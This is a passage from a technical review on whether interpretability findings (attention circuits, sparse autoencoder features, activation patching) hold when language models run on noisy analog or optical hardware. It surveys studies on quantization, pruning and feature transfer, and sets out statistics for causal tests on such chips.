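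Activation patching could show whether late layers diverge more because they inherit errors from earlier layers or because they are more sensitive to noise themselves. Researchers would give each layer the clean activations from a digital run, add noise only inside that layer, and measure the divergence there. The divergence would still grow with depth only if the late layers were more sensitive. Neither Rahman and Qian nor Yao and colleagues report this test.

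### Sensitivity also depends on the input

Some inputs are much more vulnerable to analog noise than others. *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise* (Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2026) ranked images by how sharply a network's loss gradient changes when the image changes slightly. It counted the images that a network classified correctly when run digitally but wrongly under simulated analog noise. For ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-100 image set, the failure rate was 1.34% in the lowest tenth of the ranking and 13.75% in the highest tenth. The vulnerable images were often blurred, partly hidden or taken from an unusual angle.

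These were vision networks without attention, but language models show similar signs. *State-Dependent Hybrid Computing for Robust and Efficient LLaMA 3.2-1B Inference* (2026) reports that sensitivity to noise varies with the model's uncertainty about the next token and with context length, though the paper's noise model does not represent any particular chip. In Rahman and Qian's study, BERT and RoBERTa both lost more than five F1 points on the longest SQuAD inputs and much less on short ones.

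Researchers usually identify circuits using short, clean prompts, on which the model is confident. A circuit that keeps working under noise on these prompts may still fail on ambiguous or very long ones, which matter more for safety.

### Networks that have adapted to noise

Rahman and Qian's attention results all describe how noise disturbs an existing mechanism. A network trained with noise could make that mechanism more robust or replace it.

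Pandey, Chavan and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models*, report a result that seems to favour the first possibility. During training they added random noise to the attention scores, with more noise where softmax was more sensitive. Softmax responds strongly to a small error when two tokens share the attention equally, and hardly at all when one token has all of it. They then ran a vision-language model on an edge accelerator with 15-bit arithmetic and compared its activations with those of the unquantized model. Without noise training, the cosine similarity fell almost to zero in several layers. With noise training, it stayed above 0.95 in all of them.

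The comparison used two versions of the same noise-trained model, one before quantization and one after. It shows that the model behaves consistently on different hardware, but not that its activations resemble those of the original model. The accelerator was also digital, so its rounding errors were not analog noise. A cosine similarity of 0.95 still allows an error perpendicular to the original activation and 31% as long, which is enough to hide the loss of a weak feature.

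The same study contains evidence that noise training changed the mechanism. In the image model SigLIP, attention was more diffuse after noise training than after ordinary training. Diffuse attention on a chip could therefore be a sign of damage in a network that hasn't adapted to noise, or of successful adaptation in one trained with it.

Yao and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, using vision transformers. Under heavy simulated noise, attention diverged from the original by an average of 1.27 after conventional noise-aware training. Also training the network to match the original's outputs reduced the divergence only to 1.10, while training it to match the original's attention weights reduced it to 0.18. This matters for the analog language models of Büchel and colleagues, which were also trained to match only outputs, though with much weaker noise.

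Yao and colleagues measured these divergences with the noise switched on, so the figures include both the noise's immediate effect and any lasting change in the network. Their accuracy results suggest some lasting change. With the noise switched off, the conventionally trained network scored 69.6%, whereas the original scored 86.3% even under light noise. But they don't report results for a network given the same extra training without noise, so the training itself could have caused part of the change.

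Noise can also push a network towards a very different solution. In *Walking Noise* (2022), networks trained with additive noise grew larger weights, which raised the signal above the noise. Networks trained with noise proportional to the signal in effect replaced graded signals with two-valued ones (binarisation) and became extremely robust. An explanation of the original network in terms of graded signals would no longer apply.

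### Comparing original and noise-adapted networks

A proper comparison needs three networks with the same starting weights: the original, a control that receives extra training without noise, and one that receives the same training with noise.

| Networks | Noise during measurement | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Original and control | Off | The effect of extra training |
| Control and noise-adapted | Off | The effect of adapting to noise |
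| Noise-adapted only | Off, then on | The disturbance that remains |
| Noise-adapted only | On, with several simulated chips | Variation between devices |

Researchers would need to repeat both kinds of training several times, because two runs of the same training can also produce different circuits. They would also need to measure the divergence and entropy of each attention head, including on difficult inputs, and compare activations with a method that detects small features.

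Comparing a control network with a noise-adapted one would also require causal tests, since two heads with similar attention maps can have different effects on the output. Disabling the same head in both networks would show whether it has the same effect in each. Patching activations from one network into the other would test whether later layers process them in the same way.

Comparing the two versions of Phi-3-mini that Büchel and colleagues retrained with weight clipping, one with added noise and one without, could isolate the effect of the noise without an analog chip. However, clipping may have changed the circuits in both versions.

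## Whether features found on one system hold on another

An attention map shows where a head reads from, but not what information it moves. Researchers can track that information with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations down into features from its dictionary. If a feature stands for "legal text" in the software copy of a model, researchers need to know whether it still responds to legal text on a chip. No test of this on analog hardware has been published, so the nearest evidence comes from digital models before and after compression.

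### The frozen-dictionary test

The most direct test keeps everything fixed except the system. Researchers take an SAE trained on the original model, freeze it, and run the same text through the original model and the changed one. For each feature they now have two lists of strengths, with one number per token in each, and they calculate the correlation between the lists:

c = Σₜ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √( Σₜ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σₜ(yₜ − ȳ)² )

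Here xₜ is the feature's strength at token t in the original model, yₜ is its strength in the changed model, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. A correlation of 1 means the two strengths rise and fall exactly together.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied this test to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, language models with about 70 million and 2 billion parameters. Duan rounded the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers to between 4 and 8 bits. A feature counted as surviving if its correlation stayed above 0.9, degraded if it fell between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it fell below 0.5.

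| Bits | Pythia features surviving | Pythia perplexity | Gemma features surviving | Gemma perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Most of the features that failed at 6 bits were degraded (blurred) rather than damaged (destroyed). In Gemma, 48.7% were degraded and none were damaged. At 4 bits, more than half were damaged.

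The most striking case is the 7-bit Gemma model, which predicted text better than the original even though 18.7% of its active features had degraded. Perplexity alone would have made the compression look harmless. However, Gemma's perplexity before compression was 458.5, which is extremely poor for a model of this size. Duan repeated the measurement with longer contexts and got 46.4, which is still high, and this time the 6-bit model also beat the original. The model was probably not running under normal conditions, so the improvement may not be typical. The loss of features is better supported, because Pythia shows much the same decline.

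The survival rates also depend on choices unrelated to compression. For Pythia at 6 bits, moving the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 raises survival from 62% to 80%, and moving it to 0.95 lowers survival to 44%. The layer matters even more. At layer 2 of the same model, 99.95% of features survive, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. Rounding errors from earlier layers add up, as analog noise does.

Duan could use features' behaviour in the original model to predict quite accurately which ones would survive at 6 bits. The best single predictor was a feature's peak strength. Among the quarter of features with the lowest peaks, 13% survived in Pythia and 5% in Gemma, compared with 96% and 92% of the quarter with the highest peaks. Rare features were no more fragile than common ones of similar strength.

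This is only partly reassuring for safety work. Duan counted only features that fire on more than one token in a thousand, which left 5,688 of the 32,768 features in the Pythia dictionary. A feature for something unusual, such as planning to deceive a user, could easily fire less often than that, and the survival rates would not cover it.

Duan also compared rounding with pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, using an amount of pruning that raised perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did. Of the features that failed under at least one method, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma failed under both. The rankings of features by damage were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. Some features thus seem vulnerable to weight errors in general. If so, quantization could help predict which features are most at risk on an analog chip, even if it cannot predict how many would fail.

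### Why good reconstruction can hide lost features

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in an earlier study, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They removed half the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B using Wanda, which keeps weights that receive strong inputs. They then compared the original SAE with a new one trained on the pruned model. The original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in activations passed between the pruned Gemma's layers, and the new one explained 88.3%. The gap was wider for the outputs of the feed-forward layer, at 63% against 75%. The original SAE did better than the new one on several other tests.

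Part of the disagreement may come from the compression method, since Gupte and colleagues did not test quantization. But the two studies also measured different things. A reconstruction score compares the compressed model's activation with the SAE's copy of it, not with the original model's activation. Suppose compression turned the activation for "France" into the one for "Italy". The SAE would get a perfect score for reconstructing the activation for "Italy", while Duan's test would show that the feature for France was no longer active.

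Reconstruction scores also give most weight to strong features. If a feature that accounts for 0.1% of the variance disappeared, the score would change by at most about 0.1 points, even though a safety monitor might need that feature.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares Gemma 3 1B before and after Wanda removed half of its weights. An SAE trained on the original model left only 2.4% of the variance in the pruned model's activations unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. But when a separate SAE was trained on each version, only 30.6% of the features in the original's dictionary had a match in the other. Pruning also raised the model's perplexity from 64 to about 34,000, so it could barely predict text. An SAE's ability to reconstruct the activations of a model this damaged is therefore weak evidence that its features still mean the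 same thing.

### How much noise a feature can tolerate

A short calculation connects these thresholds to analog noise. Suppose that a feature's strength has variance v across tokens, and that the hardware adds independent noise with variance s². The covariance between the clean and the noisy strength is still v, because the noise is unrelated to the signal. The variance of the noisy strength is v + s². The correlation is therefore

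c = v / √( v(v + s²) ) = 1 / √(1 + s²/v)

It is 0.9 when s²/v is about 0.235, where the noise's standard deviation is 48% of the feature's. It falls to 0.5 when s²/v is 3.

The simulated phase-change tile described earlier had an output error of about 15%, which makes the noise variance about 2% of the signal variance. A feature of average variance would have a correlation of 0.99 after one such layer. But if the error spreads evenly over all directions, a feature with a tenth of the average variance would have a correlation of about 0.90, which is at the threshold. Features with less variance would fall below it, and further layers would add more error.

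Averaging n runs reduces only the dynamic noise, whose variance becomes s²/n. If the static deviation changes the feature's strength by an amount that varies across tokens with variance b², then

c = 1 / √( 1 + b²/v + s²/(nv) )

A feature with s²/v = 0.6 and no static deviation has a correlation of 0.79 after a single run, and so does a feature with 0.3 of each. After ten runs, the first feature's correlation rises to 0.97, while the second's rises only to 0.87 and can't exceed 0.88 however many runs are added. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a single run whether a feature is intact but noisy or has changed on that chip.

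Real SAE features depart from this formula because the encoder sets weak signals to zero. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand, always with strength a, would fail the 0.9 test if noise reached it on every token with a standard deviation of just over 1.5% of a. If the encoder blocks the noise on the other 999 tokens, the limit is again about 48% of a. The limit then depends on how strongly the feature fires, not how often, which fits Duan's finding about peak strength.

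The correlation is also unaffected by changes in scale or offset. If a chip halved a feature's strength on every token, the correlation would still be 1, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold could miss most of the cases it was built to catch. An audit of a chip should therefore also report each feature's scale and offset.

### Different seeds already give different features

Researchers could instead train a new SAE on the changed system and look for the same features in both dictionaries. Unlike a frozen dictionary, the new one can include features that exist only on the new system. But even two SAEs trained on the same system don't find exactly the same features.

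Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in the other and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B. If a hardware study trained one SAE per chip and found a 40% match, the mismatch could therefore come from differences in the SAEs' starting weights, even if the chips had no effect on the features.

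Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappeared across 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the matching rule was looser because several features could be matched to the same one.

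The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. The SAEs seem to have represented that region using different sets of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing the unstable features did little harm to the model's predictions. A comparison between chips could therefore start with the stable features and compare the unstable ones only as a group.

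They also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features were stable across seeds, yet automatic explanations of the features could still score well. A sensible-sounding label is therefore not enough to show that a feature is real, and this applies to features found on a chip too.

The type of SAE also affects how many features are stable. An older type that penalises total activation had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it explained only 83% of the variance. The type in the main experiment, which keeps only the 64 strongest features for each token, explained 89%.

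Shared seeds can create the opposite problem. Borobia and colleagues found that only 1–4% of features matched between SAEs with different seeds, while 50–80% matched between SAEs trained on a model before and after mild pruning. They took the difference as proof that the effects of pruning are real. But they used seed 0 for the pruning comparisons, so both SAEs in each pair probably started from the same random directions. Features that moved little in training would then match whatever happened to the model. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from one seed.

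This may also have exaggerated the most surprising result in the pruning study, that rare features survive better than common ones. The rarest fifth of features had a 76% survival rate in Gemma 3 after 30% of its weights were removed by size alone, compared with only 15% for the most common fifth. A feature that seldom fires gets few updates in training, so it may have stayed near its starting direction in both dictionaries. Duan's frozen SAE avoids this problem and also shows more failures among frequently firing features, so the pattern is probably real, though perhaps weaker than the pruning study found.

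Borobia and colleagues found that deleting a surviving feature changed the model's output about as much as deleting a lost one, with differences of at most 1.2%, and concluded that survival does not predict importance. But their procedure replaced the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which left out about 37% of the variance in the unpruned Gemma 3. This reconstruction error alone could account for most of the measured change in both groups.

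### Carrying features across with a learned map

A feature might still exist on another chip but point in a slightly different direction or mix with neighbouring features. A frozen SAE would then perform worse, but a simple correction could fix this. Researchers can test for this by learning a map from one system's activations to the other's, a technique called model stitching.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned such maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. If h_A and h_B are the activations of the two models on the same token, the maps are

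h_A ≈ h_B P↓ + b↓ and h_B ≈ h_A P↑ + b↑

where the matrices P and the offsets b come from minimising the average squared error. An SAE for model A has encoder weights W_e and offsets b_e, and decoder weights W_d and offsets b_d. Mapping an activation from B to A, applying the SAE and mapping the result back is the same as using a new SAE on B with

W_e′ = P↓W_e, b_e′ = b↓W_e + b_e, W_d′ = W_dP↑, b_d′ = b_dP↑ + b↑

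The transferred SAEs keep the features and labels of the originals and need no further training, but they were clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. Probes transferred better. A probe trained on the smaller Pythia model and applied to the larger one through the map worked about as well as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language transferred well for some languages and badly for others. Chen and colleagues also found that features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

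One cause of these losses is that the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions, so a transferred SAE can detect features in only part of the larger model's space. Two copies of one network on different chips have the same number of dimensions, so a map between them should lose less.

A map of this kind can undo a fixed linear distortion, such as a constant mixing of neighbouring signals, but it can't remove dynamic noise or restore a feature the network no longer computes. It can also overfit, because for activations with 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, it has 5.3 million parameters. Researchers therefore have to test it on text they did not use to fit it. Even a good fit does not prove that the later layers of the two systems use the information in the same way.

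Other researchers train one dictionary for several models from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models of about a billion parameters from different developers. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but entry 500, for example, is meant to be the same feature in all four. The median correlation of a feature between models was 0.785, about 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched afterwards. That is below Duan's threshold of 0.9, but these models differ in design, vocabulary and training. If the correlation were no higher between two chips loaded with the same weights, the hardware would be changing features about as much as a change of developer does.

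Ognev and colleagues also added new models to a frozen dictionary by training only an encoder and decoder for each. When they left out each of the four models in turn and added it later, the result explained on average 98% as much variance as an SAE trained for that model alone. The same method could connect a new chip to an existing set of labelled features.

A shared feature can have different effects in different models. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each feature affects a model's output, and the scores from different models had an average correlation of only 0.48.

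Joint dictionaries can also mislead about how much two systems share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that the usual training objective favours shared features over exclusive ones, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models at once. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which many features flagged as belonging to one model turn out to be shared concepts. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that most such methods align only the numbering of features, while each model keeps its own version of the concept. A frozen dictionary is a safer starting point than a joint one for comparing chips.

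### What quantization leaves out

Quantization shows how fixed weight errors affect features, and its errors can be comparable in size to analog ones. Rounding to 5 bits gives a typical error of about 1.9% of the largest weight feeding the same output, close to the 2% that Büchel and colleagues used to train their analog version of Phi-3-mini. At 5 bits, only 38% of Pythia's features and 28% of Gemma's survived. An ordinary model run with analog errors of that size might lose a similar share of its features. A model trained to tolerate such errors should do better, at least on its outputs.

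Quantization is a poor substitute for an analog chip in other ways. Its errors never change, so it can't show how features vary between runs or devices. When Duan compared the original model with itself, every correlation was exactly 1, but on an analog chip even that comparison would show a difference. Duan also simulated only the rounding of weights, which leaves out a chip's other errors, such as voltage drop and drift.

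The biggest gap in the evidence concerns device-specific networks. Duan rounded the weights after training, so the models could not adapt to the rounding. The features of a device-specific network, by contrast, may work properly only when its own chip's deviations are present.

### The missing experiment

Pythia-70M would be a practical model for a first hardware test. Public SAEs and Duan's digital results already exist for it, and its 70 million parameters might just fit on the largest analog chips. Researchers could rehearse the whole procedure on simulated chips.

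Researchers would first use hardware-aware training to make the model tolerant of differences between devices, then load it onto perhaps five chips. Starting from the same weights, they would train two separate networks on each chip, using different random seeds. They would then run each network on the other chips and count it as device-specific only if it failed there.

Researchers should train the SAEs on the device-tolerant network running in software, not on the original Pythia, because training with noise may itself change the features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduces the number of features a network packs into its neurons. If noise injection has a similar effect, some of the features an SAE finds in the original model would already be lost before the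 network reached any chip. Researchers should also train several SAEs with different seeds and focus on the features that recur.

Every network would then process the same 200,000 tokens ten times, and the frozen SAEs would encode the activations. The informative comparisons are these:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Tolerant network, same chip, repeated runs | Dynamic noise |
| Tolerant network, same chip, loaded again | Programming errors as well |
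| Tolerant network, different chips | All static deviations |
| Two networks trained on the same chip | Ordinary variation between training runs |
| Two networks trained on different chips | The same variation, plus adaptation to each chip |

To separate noise from static deviation, researchers can split the ten runs on each chip into two groups of five and average each group. Let r_AA be the correlation between the two averages on chip A, r_BB the same for chip B, and r_AB the correlation between an average from A and one from B. The correlation with the noise removed is

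r = r_AB / √(r_AA · r_BB)

If r_AB is 0.72 and the other two correlations are both 0.90, the corrected value is 0.80, and the remaining gap below 1 is due to static differences. The threshold also needs adjusting, because both chips deviate from the software copy. A feature that correlates at exactly 0.9 with the software copy on each chip correlates at only 0.81 between chips.

With thousands of features, some will appear to change by chance. If researchers tested all 5,688 active Pythia features at the usual 5% level, about 284 would look different even on identical chips. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) shows how much correcting for this can matter. With false discoveries limited to about 10%, only 129 of 512 highly active features in Pythia-70M passed a test for relevance to a sentence's sentiment. Processing more text would not make up for having few chips,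 because five chips give only five samples of manufacturing variation.

For the device-tolerant network, features would count as stable if corrected correlations were above 0.81 between most pairs of chips, including for weak and rare features. If raw correlations were low but rose above the threshold after correction, the features would be stable but noisy. They would be good enough for research, where measurements can be averaged over many runs, but perhaps not for a monitor that has to react to a single run. If correlations stayed low after correction on chips that still gave the right answers, that would be evidence that the features are not stable.

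For device-specific networks, the baseline is how well the features match between pairs trained on the same chip. If networks from different chips matched as well as those pairs, the hardware would have had little effect on the features, even if the match was poor. If they matched worse, researchers could fit a map between them and test it on new text. If the map restored the match, the features would still exist but in shifted directions, and each chip would need only its own map.

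The strongest evidence against stable features would be networks that match well when trained on the same chip but poorly when trained on different chips, even after mapping one network's features to the other's. Researchers would then have to train and label a new dictionary for every chip.

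## Reading and altering internal states on physical hardware

To compare features or circuits between chips, researchers need access to the activations inside each chip. How much access they have depends mainly on where the hardware converts its signals to digital form.

### What researchers can read and change

Hybrid chips, which multiply in analog form and do the rest digitally, are the easiest to study. Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) describe one from IBM in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*. Each core has a 256-by-256 grid of weights and a separate analog-to-digital converter for each of its 256 outputs. Digital circuits rescale the converted numbers, apply the activation function and round the result to 8 bits before sending it on. If a layer is too large for one core, the chip adds the cores' partial results digitally, so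 researchers could even read each partial result.

On this prototype, activations leave the chip after each layer, and a processor on the test board carries them to the next. Researchers could copy or replace them there without touching the analog circuits. But sending activations off the chip is a limitation of the prototype, and the designers plan to transfer them on the chip instead. Researchers could then read activations only if the manufacturer provided a way to do so.

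The transformer hardware that Büchel and colleagues assume computes attention digitally, so researchers could also read the attention patterns, keys and values. They could not read the individual products inside a column, because the converter receives only the sum.

Changing an activation is harder than on a GPU, because the converters clip and round their inputs. A steering vector can push an activation beyond a layer's fixed input range, where it is clipped, and rounding can erase a change smaller than half an 8-bit step (about 0.4% of the range's limit). Researchers therefore need to record the value that entered the grid as well as the value they requested.

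Optical networks are harder to read because measuring light usually removes some of it. *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks* (Pai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a chip that multiplies by sending light through a mesh of interferometers, with digital nonlinear steps between layers. Small gratings along the waveguides each divert about 3% of the light to an infrared camera, so a signal that passes ten of them keeps only about 74% of its power.

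The camera also records only the light's power, not its phase. Phase determines whether two beams reinforce or cancel each other when they meet, so two internal states with the same power everywhere can produce different outputs. Pai and colleagues could measure phase, but only at the edges of the mesh.

*Non-invasive light observer* (2013) demonstrates a less intrusive sensor, a contactless probe that absorbs no measurable light and shifts the light's phase by as little as 0.2 milliradians. *Training of photonic neural networks through in situ backpropagation* (2018) calls for nearly lossless detectors inside the network because its training method needs to measure the light there. Optical chips trained this way would therefore have built-in sensors that interpretability researchers could also use.

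Researchers can often control the light inside a mesh by choosing its input, even though they cannot simply set the internal light to a chosen value. Let U₁ be the part of the mesh before some cross-section and U₂ the part after it, so that an input x produces the output U₂U₁x. To replace the state at the cross-section with z, researchers can send in U₁⁻¹z, and the rest of the mesh will respond as if they had patched the state directly. This method requires a linear mesh with little loss, and it is only as accurate as their knowledge of U₁.

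Neither approach would help much with the block of patterned glass that Wright and colleagues propose. Light would perform the whole forward pass, including the nonlinear steps, and detectors would measure only the result. A version with a trillion parameters would have about 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs. Wright and colleagues also assume that operations inside the glass can be very noisy as long as they add up to an accurate output. If an output is the sum of 10,000 equal contributions with independent noise, each contribution is 100 times noisier than the sum, relative to its size. Even a perfect internal sensor would then need 10,000 repeats to measure one contribution as precisely as the output.

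Wright and colleagues expect reverse engineering to be "practically impossible at microscopic scales". They suggest building such models from modules, partly to make them more interpretable. The boundaries between modules would be natural places for sensors.

Measuring a nanowire network can change it, because current alters the junctions it passes through. An experimenter can check for this by running the same test input before and after each measurement, but this would detect a change only after it had happened.

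### Estimating the effective weights

If researchers can control a tile's inputs and read its outputs, they can estimate the weights it actually applies. The simplest method is to set one input to 1 and the others to 0, average the outputs over n runs, and subtract the average output when all inputs are 0. If the error in that baseline is negligible, each weight's standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one reading.

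Driving all the inputs at once can give much more precise estimates of the weights from the same number of runs. *Closed-Form Optimal Weight Splitting for Matrix-Vector Multiply on Noisy In-Memory Accelerators* (2026) treats read noise as adding a fixed variance σ² to each output, whatever the weights. If a tile has N inputs and there is time for R runs, driving one input at a time then gives each weight R/N runs and a variance of Nσ²/R. Setting every input to +1 or −1 in uncorrelated patterns makes every run informative about every weight, which reduces the variance to σ²/R. With 256 inputs, the standard error is 16 times smaller, as long as the patterns do not saturate the converters. The advantage disappears if all the noise comes from the memory cells, because driving more cells then adds more noise.

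Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues drove all the inputs together. They programmed random weights W into each core, sent in 2,048 random input vectors x and measured the outputs y. Their estimate of the effective weights was the matrix Ŵ that minimised the sum of ‖y − Ŵx‖². This splits the total error in two:

y − Wx = (Ŵx − Wx) + (y − Ŵx)

The first bracket is the error from wrong weights. The second is the error that no fixed set of weights can explain, from sources such as read noise, leakage, voltage drop and nonlinear converters. When the researchers used one memory device per weight, wrong weights caused nearly all the error. Using up to two devices per weight reduced the first error, and the second became noticeable. So as programming improves, a larger share of the remaining error may be the kind that no fixed set of weights can explain.

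Voltage drop shows why such a list is incomplete. Suppose that the inputs to a column would together produce a current of 1 in a perfect circuit, and that wire resistance reduces each contribution by 5% multiplied by the total current. One input supplies 0.2 of that current. Three reasonable measurements of its contribution then give three answers:

| Measurement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
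| Drive the input alone | 0.2 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.2) | 0.198 |
| Its share when all inputs are on | 0.2 × (1 − 0.05 × 1) | 0.190 |
| Fall in the total when it is switched off | 0.95 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.8) | 0.182 |

The highest and lowest results differ by about 8%, and averaging them does not help because none of the difference is random. Ablation, which sets an input to zero, gives the lowest result because removing one input makes all the others slightly stronger. Replacing the input with its average value would disturb the others less.

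*X-CHANGR* (2019) describes errors from wire resistance as very difficult to estimate because they depend on every input, every stored value and the position in the grid. *RxNN* (2018) reports that errors in a 64 by 64 grid with fixed conductances varied noticeably with the inputs, but much less than when the conductances changed. One set of effective weights may therefore describe the grid reasonably well until someone reprograms the chip.

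The test inputs should also resemble real ones. Rasch and colleagues found that their simplified model underestimated voltage drop by roughly a factor of five when the inputs were correlated, as activations in a working network often are. Weights fitted to random inputs could miss the same effect. Researchers could instead fit the weights to activations recorded from the network in use and check them on held-out recordings.

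A chip's effective weights can be accurate even if its individual cells are not. In *Gradient descent-based programming of analog in-memory computing cores*, Büchel, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2023) adjusted the cells' conductances together until the core gave the right products for random inputs, rather than programming each cell to its own target. This raised an image classifier's accuracy by 1.26% on two real cores. With this method, the core's response to inputs is a better guide to its computation than a reading of each cell.

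### Causal tests on a noisy device

Most causal tests assume that there is no noise. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, explicitly assumes that the activations and output are deterministic for a fixed input and intervention. Dynamic noise on an analog chip breaks this assumption, so researchers have to compare averages over many runs.

With n runs in each arm of the experiment, one arm with the intervention and one without, the difference between the averages has a standard error (SE) of s√(2/n), where s is the output's standard deviation from run to run. Let d be the change that the intervention makes to the mean. At the 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 SE. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 SE above that threshold. This gives d = 2.80 SE, and therefore

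n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d² ≈ 15.7 s²/d²

| Effect relative to noise, d/s | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |

The earlier figure of 32 runs for an effect half the size of the noise is too low, because the test would miss it about half the time. The smallest numbers in the table are also slightly too low, because researchers have to estimate s as well.

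Searching through many components takes more runs. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about seven false positives. Dividing the 5% by 144 prevents this, but raises the number of runs needed per arm for d = s/2 from 63 to about 157.

Fortunately, a claim about the average effect over many prompts does not need 63 repeats of each. If the true effect varies between prompts with variance τ², then m prompts with r runs per arm give an average effect with variance

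τ²/m + 2s²/(mr)

Adding prompts reduces both terms, while adding repeats reduces only the second, so the best use of a fixed number of runs is to include as many prompts as possible and run each once per arm. Repeats are necessary when the claim is about a single prompt, such as one that triggered a dangerous answer.

The formula for n also assumes that noise is independent between runs. Büchel and colleagues attribute read noise to 1/f noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, so neighbouring runs tend to have similar errors. If an experimenter completed all the normal runs before the altered ones, slow changes in the chip could look like an effect of the intervention. Mixing the two kinds of run in random order protects against this.

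In activation patching, the saved activation also contains noise from the run that produced it. If an experimenter inserts the same recording 63 times, every repeat contains the same error, and averaging the results cannot remove it. Recording a new source run for each repeat solves the problem. Averaging many recordings before inserting them would also remove the noise, but the result might be cleaner than any activation the later layers normally receive.

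Noise can also bias a common score. To measure how much of a lost behaviour a patch restores, Asiaee uses

(g_patch − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

where g is a measure of the behaviour, such as the difference between the scores for the right and wrong answers. The clean run shows the behaviour, the corrupted run has a changed prompt that removes it, and the score sets results below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Suppose a patch has no effect and noise gives the ratio a standard deviation of 0.2. The negative results become zero while the positive ones remain, so the average score is 0.08. A useless component would appear to restore 8% of the behaviour. Averaging the runs before calculating the score largely avoids this.

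Checking results during an experiment and stopping at the first significant difference produces too many false positives. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often someone looks at the data. These could also work on a noisy chip if each test samples new noise along with a new input and intervention. They would not protect against drift, because drift changes the quantity being estimated.

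Noise makes interactions between components especially hard to measure. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one site at a time can miss these interactions. To test whether one attention head's effect depends on another, researchers need four conditions: neither head changed, each changed alone, and both changed. Kadu and colleagues tested two connected heads in a GPT-2 small circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence. Changing the first head altered the second's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

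Such a small interaction would be almost impossible to measure on a noisy chip. The comparison involves four averages, so the number of runs needed per condition doubles to 31.4 s²/I², where s is the size of the noise and I is the size of the interaction. If the second head's effect is half the size of the noise, detecting an interaction of 2.62% of that effect would take about 183,000 runs in each of the four conditions. Detecting one of 20% would take about 3,140 runs per condition.

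### Patching from one device into another

Patching can also test whether two chips represent information in the same way. Suppose two networks start with the same weights and are then trained on different chips, A and B. In the earlier example of capital cities, a researcher would save the activation for France from chip A and insert it at the same place in chip B's run for Italy. If B's answer changes from Rome to Paris, B's later layers can use A's representation of the country. No published experiment of this kind appears to exist.

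An unchanged answer has several possible explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists three that apply even within one model: the inserted value may not fit its new context, redundant circuits may produce the original answer anyway, or the information may be spread over more of the network than the patch covers. With two chips, A might also encode the information along a different direction or in a different layer than B does. Even a difference in scale could push the patched value beyond B's input range.

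Additional patches can narrow this down:

| Patch into chip B | What it means if the answer changes to Paris |
|---|---|
| B's own activation for France | The patch works at this place on B |
| A's activation for France | B can use A's representation directly |
| A's activation for France, after a learned map | A has the information, but in a different form |
| A's activation for an unrelated prompt | The change is not specific to France |

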